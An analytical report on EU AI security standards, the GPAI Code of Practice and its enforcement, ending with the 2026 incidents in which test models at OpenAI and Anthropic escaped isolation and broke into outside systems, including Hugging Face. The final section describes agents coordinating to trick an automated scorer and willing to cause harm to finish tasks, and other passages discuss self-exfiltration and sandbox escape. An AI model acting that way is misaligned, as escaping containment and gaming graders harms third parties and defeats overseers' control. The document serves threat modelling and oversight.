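Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for high-risk AI at the European Commission's request. Their May draft on security, prEN 18282, is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The full text costs about €150, according to the German standards body's order page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The free sample contains the list of contents, the introduction, the scope and some of the definitions, so it shows the draft's structure but not its detailed requirements.

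Clause 5 sets out a framework that connects threats, vulnerabilities and measures. The table shows the clauses that follow, with example entries that a fictional maker of loan-assessment software might write under each. The examples do not come from the draft.

| Clause | Subject | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Circumstances and assets | Forty banks send repayment records every month. The records and the model are both assets |
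| 7 | Vulnerabilities | The model learns from new records that nobody checks by hand |
| 8 | Threats | A fraudster alters records so that bad borrowers look reliable |
| 9 | Risks | Banks lose money, and honest applicants may face unfair refusals. The product director accepts the risk that remains |
| 10 | Measures | The software holds back any batch of records that differs sharply from earlier ones |
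| 11 | Testing | Testers alter 1% of the records in a copy and compare the model's decisions |
| 12 | Documentation | A dated record links all the entries above |

This is close to Shostack's four questions, though the draft puts vulnerabilities before threats. Clauses 7 and 8 each end with a part on its links to the other clause and to the measures, which is a form of traceability. A binding annex lists AI-specific assets. The draft defines "circumstances" as short-term conditions that shape the risk, not the system's long-term environment. For the loan company, an example might be a merger that suddenly brings in a million unfamiliar records.

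Clause 10 takes its structure from Article 15(5). It has a part for each of the five attacks and weaknesses in the article, and each part has headings for the five kinds of measure. Against data poisoning, the loan company might:

- prevent it by limiting who can edit the records
- detect it by looking for sudden changes
- respond by stopping the next retraining
- resolve it by restoring the old records and retraining the model
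- control it by requiring a person to approve every large loan.

In the draft, "control" means limiting or containing the consequences of an attack over time. One example is the fictional engineering firm's rule that its email assistant cannot open tender folders.

Threats to generative AI get a single part of about a page at the end of the clause, without separate headings for the five measures, while the rest of the clause takes up about eleven pages. This looks thin for a standard that will apply to products built on language models, since OWASP ranks prompt injection as their leading risk. The definitions are more up to date, as they cover direct and indirect prompt injection and extend data poisoning to documents that a system retrieves while in use.

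The clause on testing has headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, "Composite and red-team testing", "Life cycle triggers" and "Attacker knowledge assumptions". The last is welcome because what an attacker knows can change a result a great deal, as Nasr and colleagues found.

The last heading in the clause is "Acceptance criteria", and according to the scope, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a defence is adequate. These criteria will be hard to write, because a maximum attack success rate would mean little unless the standard also fixed the test conditions.

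The draft also lets the developer use another measure if a technique is not reasonably attainable, and justify it in the technical documentation. This is fair because some attacks on AI have no known fix, but an authority can judge the justification only if the documentation explains the threat as well as the defence.

### One process, separate records

The draft prEN 18282 provides methods for finding AI-specific threats and risks, which developers can then consider within the risk management for the whole AI system. Another draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers that wider process. The introduction to prEN 18282 states that the document "does not establish a separate risk management system", but clause 12 has separate headings for documenting circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, and measures and testing, which together make up most of a threat model.

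A threat model can fit into a risk management system, because the system is a process for making decisions and the threat model is a document that informs them. The loan company can keep its threat model as a separate document and decide on the risks in it at the same meeting as all the others. Considering them together is useful because security measures can cause other harm. For example, a security team working alone might not notice if its filter for suspicious repayment records also discarded those of honest people with unusual jobs, which would make the model judge such people less accurately.

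A threat model written only for the AI Act's risk management would probably be incomplete. The draft contains two definitions of risk. The general one comes from the AI Act and combines the probability and severity of harm, and the Act's main concern is harm to people. The definition of cybersecurity risk comes from the Cyber Resilience Act and concerns loss or disruption from an incident, with a note that mentions harm to an organisation. A competitor that steals a loan company's model seriously damages the company but may not harm any applicants. The threat model should include this theft even if it is of little relevance to the AI Act file.

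### An attack that crosses the boundary

DIN's project description, *Artificial intelligence*, states that prEN 18282 covers security specifically for AI and "not conventional cybersecurity". This makes sense because standards for passwords, networks and software updates already exist, and a second set could contradict them. But attackers can exploit both AI-specific and conventional weaknesses. The table follows an invented attack on the loan company.

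| Step | Within the scope of prEN 18282? |
|---|---|
| A fraudster tricks an engineer into revealing a password | No |
| The fraudster logs in and alters repayment records, so that everyone who works for a certain employer seems to repay on time | Yes, as data poisoning |
| The model retrains and starts to approve anyone who names that employer | Yes, as the effect of the poisoning |
| The fraudster deletes the log of the changes | No |

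Suppose the company tests the two kinds of security separately. In the poisoning test, the testers assume that an attacker can alter 1% of the records, and the model's decisions hardly change. In the penetration test, other testers steal an engineer's password and report that the account can edit the data. Both reports go into the file, but nobody notices that the second invalidates the 1% assumption in the first, because an attacker with this password could alter every record.

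Parts of the draft could be used to address this. A composite test could follow the whole attack, and an advisory annex has a section on including AI in a company's general security management. CEN and CENELEC are also preparing a guide to how the AI Act standards relate to one another, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, but it will contain no requirements. A company that works through the standards one at a time could still satisfy each one and miss the connection.

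This is the strongest practical reason for a separate threat model in Europe. Such a model covers the whole system, so it can describe the fraudster's attack from the stolen password to the deleted log, and the compliance file can cite the relevant parts under each standard.

### A standard that covers more: ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, has already published a standard that covers both kinds of security. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) has 13 principles that cover the stages from design to disposal. Principle 3 is to evaluate the threats and manage the risks, and Principle 9 is to carry out appropriate testing. Others cover protection of the infrastructure and the supply chain, so the standard would apply to both the stolen password and the poisoned records.

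The standard defines threat modelling as finding and addressing threats to a system "during its design and development phases". A strict reading of this definition would exclude the reviews after incidents that Kohnfelder and Shostack recommend, though later principles cover updates and monitoring. The standard also indicates who is mainly responsible for each principle. This would help the loan company, which trains its model on records that the banks supply, because each side might otherwise assume that the other checks for tampering.

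ETSI's EN 304 223 has 16 pages and prEN 18282 has more than 50, so the ETSI standard probably covers each attack in less detail. A companion document explains how to check whether a system meets the ETSI standard. ETSI also makes its standards publicly available, which suits small developers. But EN 304 223 does not have the legal effect under the AI Act that prEN 18282 could gain. A developer could sensibly organise its threat model around ETSI's principles now and add the detail of prEN 18282 once it is final.

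### How the Cyber Resilience Act can count

Some high-risk AI systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Such a system can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the EU added it to the AI Act in 2026 to make it more visible.

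The exemption applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity, the formal statement that a product meets the law, covers the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A manufacturer that has dealt with passwords and updates but ignored data poisoning would still have to address data poisoning. The exemption does not cover Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

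Where the exemption applies, one threat model can support both files, since the Cyber Resilience Act already requires a cybersecurity risk assessment. Many developers will not be able to use the exemption, because the Act excludes medical devices, including the X-ray software, and mostly leaves out software offered purely as an online service. The supporting standards are also at an early stage. The first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

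### The postponed dates

The Commission asked in May 2023 for the AI standards to be delivered by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Partly because of the delay, the EU postponed the high-risk requirements by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for those inside regulated products.

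| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 January 2027 | Planned publication of prEN 18282 as a full standard |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 applies to stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act applies in full |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 applies to high-risk systems inside regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems for public authorities must comply |

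The European Union has moved AI in machinery to the machinery law, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements there that apply by August 2028.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a type of system, not just individual copies, so a company that sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 15. A developer that discovers a serious weakness in such a product may hesitate to redesign it, because a significant change would make all the requirements apply at once. Buyers of exempt systems therefore have good reason to ask for a threat model themselves.

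### Where the draft stands, and what a finished standard would give

The public enquiry on prEN 18282, in which national standards bodies collect comments, closed in Germany on 15 July 2026. No sign of the result has appeared publicly since. In October, European Parliament Research counted one finished standard for high-risk AI and said the rest were still in development. The January publication date comes from the draft's catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which still listed the draft at the enquiry stage.

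The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, about nine months after the enquiry began. According to Digital Policy Alert, it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the EU cited it in the Official Journal. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would gain legal effect in about May 2027, and developers of stand-alone systems would then have roughly seven months to apply it.

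CEN and CENELEC have a faster process for AI standards, but it could leave known faults in the text. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that AI standards with a positive enquiry can skip the formal vote, and that comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, an expert who pointed out in June that the part on generative AI is too short may see it published unchanged. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies work.

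When a standard is cited in the Official Journal, systems built to it gain a "presumption of conformity". Authorities assume that these systems meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Following the standard is still voluntary, and a draft creates no presumption.

Without a cited standard, each developer has to make its own case. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests what the evidence might look like. Its yes-or-no items include penetration tests and vulnerability scans, but deciding whether the protections are "strong and appropriate" requires judgement in context. A cited standard would give developers and authorities a common basis for that judgement. It would also help some manufacturers avoid an outside assessment. Certain product laws let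 a company assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the company can use this option only if harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

For security, the presumption would probably be partial, because Article 15(5) requires resilience against the exploitation of system vulnerabilities in general, and prEN 18282 addresses only those specific to AI. The loan company could follow every clause and still have to show by other means that a stolen password does not give access to its training data. The presumption also cannot cover new attacks until CEN and CENELEC revise the standard and the EU cites the revision. Article 8, in the amended text that Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, requires developers to take account of the "generally acknowledged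 state of the art". If researchers publish a new way to poison loan data in 2028, the company should add it to the threat model and test for it without waiting for the standard's next edition.

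## General-purpose models in Europe: what developers show the AI Office

The loan company might build its software on a language model from OpenAI, Google or Mistral. The AI Act has separate rules for the developers of such general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, which could cause large-scale harm across the EU. A model falls into this category by default if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer answers to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, rather than to the national authorities that supervise the loan company.

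Article 55 of the Act gives these developers four duties:

- evaluate the model, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing (red-teaming)
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55's testing duty is mostly about what the model can do and how people could misuse it, while its cybersecurity duty is about break-ins and theft.

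The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, specifies who should attack the model, how hard they should try and what the record should contain, details that Article 55 leaves out. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* has ten commitments. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a developer complies with the Act. In a statement in the chapter, the independent experts who led the drafting said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the training threshold within a few years.

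### The Framework and the Model Report

Companies that sign the Code write two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how a company manages risk across all its models, and the Model Report usually covers a single model.

In the Framework, the developer divides each major risk into tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and outlines the defences each tier requires. Suppose a developer in Lyon sets three tiers for cyber-attacks. A tier 1 model helps amateurs exploit known flaws, a tier 2 model finds new flaws in widely used software, and a tier 3 model breaks into a defended company network without help. The company's best model is at tier 2. Under the Code, the company must estimate when it will have a tier 3 model. The AI Office can then ask whether the tier 3 defences will be ready in time.

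The developer reviews the Framework at least every 12 months, and must do so sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. An incident with another company's similar model can also require an early review. Kohnfelder and Shostack similarly recommend that engineers reconsider a threat model after an attack on someone else's product. Each update has a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes.

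The Model Report has to explain why the model's risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. For example, the Lyon company might write that its case fails if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on most of its cyber-attack questions. The report also contains all the evaluation results that matter for systemic risk, how the testers scored them, and the testers' access and resources. Annex IV, which covers high-risk systems, doesn't require most of this.

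The Code also requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who would misuse it in the developer's own scenarios. They must also test the safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks. A near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of old prompts would be hard to defend under this standard.

For each relevant evaluation, the developer supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These help the AI Office see what a test was like, but they are a weak check on rare failures. If 2% of the answers are dangerous, the chance that five samples include none of them is 0.98^5, or about 90%. The AI Office would need about 150 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It can ask for more samples, and the developer must in any case include any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

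Developers have to update the Model Report when something seriously weakens their case that the risks are acceptable, such as a new ability or access to new tools. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must update the report before putting the changed version on the market. They also send an update on their most capable models at least every six months unless, for instance, nothing relevant has changed. This schedule suits AI better than the three-year cycle of the bank tests.

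The Code also tries to keep people from judging their own work. In its suggested arrangement, the heads of research or product are responsible for managing the risks, and an executive who runs neither is responsible for monitoring them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification, and offers a checklist.

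### Risk scenarios and threat models

Every signatory has to examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people.

The developer also has to look for other risks. For each risk, it writes scenarios and works out how the model could lead to the harm. The Code calls this "risk modelling". According to its glossary, people often call this threat modelling, but the Code does not use that term because it has "a specific meaning in cybersecurity".

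A risk scenario starts with harm to society, while a security threat model starts with a system and its attackers. In one of the Lyon company's scenarios, criminals use its model to shut down hospitals. They could pay for ordinary access and jailbreak the model, or steal a copy and remove its safeguards. The Code covers jailbreaks under safety and theft under security. A company that assigns jailbreaks and theft to different teams should give both teams the same scenario, or each may assume the criminals will use the route the other team handles.

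Under the Code, the Model Report must describe the attackers, the defences and how the defences are meant to stop the attackers. The Code does not require a separate security threat model, and the report need not cover every data flow and trust boundary. The Lyon company could keep that detail in its own threat model and cite a dated version in the report.

Some security problems fall mostly outside the Code. EchoLeak exposed the data of companies that used Copilot, but nobody stole a model and the harm was not systemic. The chapter applies to models rather than the products built on them, though developers must consider how they expect others to use the model. A firm that buys an email assistant therefore can't rely on the model developer's report to cover this kind of leak.

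### Naming the attackers

The security commitment is mainly about the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't recall a stolen copy.

The developer first writes a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a government, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects. The Code describes the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have substantial infrastructure for cyber-attacks but no access to the company.

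Readers can use this to judge a penetration test. Ten people working for four months put in about 170 person-weeks. The two testers in the X-ray example worked for ten days, or about four person-weeks. A test of that size that failed to reach the Lyon company's model would have used about a fortieth of the effort that the Security Goal has to allow for.

The Code doesn't name government hackers as a required category. They would come under "other expected threat actors", so the developer decides whether to expect them, taking into account what its models can do now and are likely to do soon. The developer of a leading model would struggle to argue that no foreign government wants the model. The AI Office can challenge the developer's decision because the Model Report has to describe the security goal.

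Under the Code of Practice, insiders include employees, spies who have got jobs at the company, and AI models themselves. A model might copy its own parameters out of storage, which the Code calls self-exfiltration. The Code also covers accidental leaks. This range of threats is much broader than the "unauthorised third parties" in Article 15 of the AI Act.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief could get something better for free. But the theft could still ruin the developer, so the developer's own threat model should still include it. For a model that is not exempt, the duty lasts until the developer publishes the parameters or securely deletes them, so a retired model left on a forgotten disk still needs protection.

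### Tracing a theft through the appendix

An appendix to the Code pairs each security aim with a measure. A developer can substitute another measure that achieves the same aim, but must justify it in the Model Report. The table shows how some of these measures apply to the theft of the Lyon company's model. Its tests and results are invented.

| Route to the parameters | Measure in the Code | Test and result |
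|---|---|---|
| An engineer copies them to a private device | Access controls, with an alert if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device | A tester copies a dummy file. The alert arrives after four minutes |
| A thief takes a disk from the data centre | Strong encryption, with the keys on a security chip | Testers remove a disk and cannot read it |
| An attacker reads them from memory while the model runs | Hardware that isolates the computation, where appropriate | No test yet |
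| An attacker extracts them through software that has access | A limit on the rate of output | Testers get one gigabyte an hour per account |
| A spy gets a job at the company | Background checks | Testers apply with a false employment history. One of three passes |
| The model copies itself out | A sandbox, meaning a closed-off computing environment | Testers instruct the model to move a marker file outside. It succeeds in 1 of 500 runs |

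Each result needs interpretation, as the output limit shows. If the parameters fill two terabytes, a thief limited to one gigabyte an hour needs 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing. But the limit applies per account, so a thief with ten accounts needs only about eight days. A better limit would apply to all accounts combined.

The sandbox result is more worrying because a developer may run a model millions of times during training and testing. At that scale, even one escape in 500 could mean many escapes. The memory test is missing, so nobody knows whether that defence works.

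The developer also keeps a register of every stored copy of the model's parameters, limits who can access them, and checks those permissions at least every six months. It trains staff to recognise insider threats and checks training data for signs of tampering.

To check that the defences work, the appendix calls for frequent red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who report flaws in public-facing systems, and periodic tests of staff integrity. It calls for independent outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the developer makes that judgement first. If it decides its own experts are good enough, the AI Office receives the developer's account of its security and no outside report. This is the weakest part of the security commitment. The EU requires its largest banks to hire outside testers even though those banks have large security teams.

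### When outsiders must evaluate the model

The Code requires independent external evaluators, as well as the developer's own team, to test the model for systemic risk, unless one of two exemptions applies.

One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario, the new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks (allowing for negligible error), and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The reference model must have completed the full risk process or been on the market before July 2025, and there must be no other reason to think it unsafe.

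This saves developers from paying for outside tests of every small or older-style model. But equal scores can hide a difference if the benchmark has become too easy. Two models that both score 99% on a set of hacking puzzles may perform very differently against a real network. A developer that relies on this exemption has to justify it in the Model Report, and the AI Office should check whether the benchmarks could have shown a difference.

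The other exemption applies when a developer searches early and still can't appoint qualified evaluators. The Code gives the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exemption is necessary if evaluators are scarce, but it also lets a model reach the market without an outside evaluation when no qualified evaluator is available.

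To count as independent, an evaluator must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, or be managed by it. The Code doesn't specify how much paid work creates financial dependence. A single contract probably doesn't, but a small company that gets most of its income from one developer would be hard to call independent.

Evaluators also need expertise, secure working methods, and adequate time and access. Access can include the model version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That would be a large improvement for the testers who told Axios they now get days instead of weeks.

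After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules and avoid serious harm, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections matter because outside researchers may look for problems that neither the developer nor its chosen evaluators considered.

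### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

| Document | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text within five business days of approval | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Model Report | Full text by the time of release, apart from anything national security law requires the developer to remove | A summary, on the same condition |
| Reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers | Any that are available, as far as confidentiality allows | No duty on the developer to publish them |
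| Serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty to publish |
| Detailed records of evaluations and safeguards | On request, for at least ten years after release | No duty to publish |

Developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. A developer can submit the Model Report on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has received an interim version. People could use a model for three weeks before the AI Office has the full evidence. An FDA reviewer, by contrast, can keep a device off the market while questions remain.

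The public summaries leave out anything that would weaken the defences or reveal sensitive business information. It is reasonable to withhold a list of storage locations or unfixed flaws, but less so to withhold how long outsiders spent on the tests, because that figure would help readers without helping thieves. The Code neither requires nor forbids developers to publish it.

### Developers outside the Code

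A company that refuses to sign the Code still has all the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects developers to have signed the Code or to have complied another way with its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU, so this comes from direct experience, though the firm also gains if developers feel they need advice.

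A company outside the Code would do well to list each of the Code's commitments and show what it does instead. For model theft, instead of using the Code's Security Goal, it might have outside testers attack its live systems for three months, as in the bank tests. That could be stronger evidence than many signatories provide. But the company would have to persuade the AI Office of this, while a signatory can point to a measure the Code already accepts.

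### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce it. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists what changed on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now:

- demand information
- demand access to a model so that it can run evaluations
- require a developer to reduce a risk
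- restrict the supply of a model, or have it withdrawn or recalled
- issue fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

It still prefers to begin with technical discussions, and uses these powers when discussions are not enough.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets evaluators ask for the source code, the parameters and the computers that run the model, and for at least as much access as the developer's own staff have. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious harm, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The developer gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it.

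The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the developer might learn the test questions and train its next model on them. But logs also help detect theft, and they would be off while outsiders may have access to the model's parameters. The Commission must check that its experts have security procedures, which reduces this risk. A developer should still include the Commission's access in its threat model and agree in advance who will monitor the system while the logs are off.

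The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Only some developers of the most advanced models received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with others.

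The questions about theft cover the part of the Code with the least outside evidence. A developer that has never commissioned an outside security review must now explain its defences to an authority that can fine it for not answering. Virkkunen did not name the companies, and the answers are not public.

In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the demand on 9 October. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model escaped containment, say whether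 any affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

Answering that last question in effect means showing how two versions of a threat model differ, which is easy only if the company has kept both.

Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are harder to monitor. It is unclear whether this was a further request or part of the October one.

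The latest news, from 6 December, is in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Any proceedings would face a legal obstacle because the AI Act exempts research. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption covers tests inside a company. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The Code supports that view, since signatories agree to manage risks during development as well as after release, and its list of security measures includes sandboxes. But the Code is only a way of complying with the Act and can't extend it, so if the lawyers are right, a signatory could break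 its commitment on sandboxes without violating the Act.

### Whether the AI Office can check what it receives

The most common criticism is that the AI Office has too few people for this work. In July 2025, the chairs who led drafting of the chapter endorsed a call for 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, because companies and other governments compete for the same specialists.

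Before the new powers took effect, Virkkunen told the Polish MEP Piotr Müller that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Virkkunen also pointed to support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June, who advise on evaluation methods and systemic risks. The panel contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

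The answer is only partly convincing. Forty people is less than half the staff the chairs wanted for the safety unit. If 15 companies have duties under Article 55, that leaves fewer than three people per company to read long technical reports, question them and run tests. The panel brings expertise, but most of its members work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, so they have other jobs. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups and other signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as those about evaluation results.

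Outside evaluators could make up for some of the shortage, but critics also worry that there are too few of them. The Code's exemption for failed searches suggests that its drafters expected developers to have trouble finding evaluators. The Commission may face the same problem. Under its implementing rules, it must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer in question, or any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but the people with the most practice testing advanced models often have such contracts. The Commission can speed up appointments by keeping a standing list of experts and appointing members of the Scientific Panel directly, but this does not increase the number of people who can do the work.

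## Security tests that reached outside systems in 2026: revising a threat model

In 2026, models in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers entered real systems belonging to outside organisations. The tests measured how well the models could hack, so the developers had left off some of the safeguards used in their public products.

OpenAI's case is the best documented. In July its models broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases it found, the earliest from April. In August Anthropic found a fourth,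 from January.

In 2026, the developers' assumption that their test environments were isolated from the internet proved false. So did the common assumption in threat models that attackers are people. The fictional engineering firm's table of attackers, for example, lists outsiders, users, insiders and suppliers, but not the assistant itself.

### Recording an assumption

If a threat model says only that the test environment is isolated, nobody has a particular reason to check. A more useful record has four parts:

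- the assumption, in words precise enough to be proved wrong
- the owner, who is one named person
- the observation that would refute the assumption
- the review that follows, including who can stop the work in the meantime.

Anthropic's cases show why the owner matters. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the model did have access, and neither company knew. When two organisations share a system, each can easily assume that the other has checked it.

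The observation that would refute the assumption has to be specific enough for a person or a program to notice, such as a test machine contacting an outside address, rather than just "a failure of isolation". Anthropic acknowledges that checking for internet access before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Since the fourth case dates from January, the assumption was false for some tests about six months before anyone noticed.

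### Whether the signs in May should have triggered a review

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
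| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert, six days after the main break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the break-in the next day |

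OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that describe these warnings differently. The shorter one says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says only that they "could have".

Forbidden internet access directly contradicts the assumption that a test is isolated, so the team that saw it in May did not have to work out whether the agents were dangerous. If that assumption had been written down, the team would have known whom to tell. Nearly six weeks after the first sighting, the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

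The best defence of OpenAI's response in May is that the warning looked less clear at the time. Rules on internet access varied between research projects, so a forbidden connection could have looked like a wrong setting. A developer that halted everything for each oddity would get little done, and its staff might stop reporting them. But a review need not halt anything, and in May it could have taken the owner of the assumption and two engineers an afternoon.

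The defence is much weaker for 27 June, when responders already knew that the activity came from a hacking test. On 5 July, OpenAI closed the weakness it had found, but agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Anyone reviewing the assumption would also have asked whether there were other ways out and why separate agents were working together.

Outsiders have checked only part of this history. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The public account of May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

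### The model as a possible attacker

The EU's Code of Practice already counts AI models among a developer's possible insiders, and OWASP's list of risks for agents includes "rogue agents". Threat modellers can use the 2026 incidents as evidence when they describe the threat from the model itself.

A model may target a system for reasons that have little to do with the system's value. METR and Redwood Research told Fortune that the agents that reached Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer for their hacking test worked, so that they could trick it. They were not after money or state secrets. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. A team that lists likely targets by asking what a thief would want could miss such a system, so it should also ask what would help a model finish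 its task, especially one that may be impossible.

The number of attackers can also be large. Forlini reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 of them took part in the attack. The Code's Security Goal, by comparison, has developers plan for outside attackers equivalent to about ten experienced professionals. OpenAI's technical report advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, or that the attention of a few people limits its speed.

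Some readers will object that "attacker" implies a hostile purpose. In September, after a longer investigation of its cases, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task. It still found no sign that they had goals beyond the task. Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation that the models had apparently believed everything they found was part of a simulation. It had described the cases on that basis as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's training.

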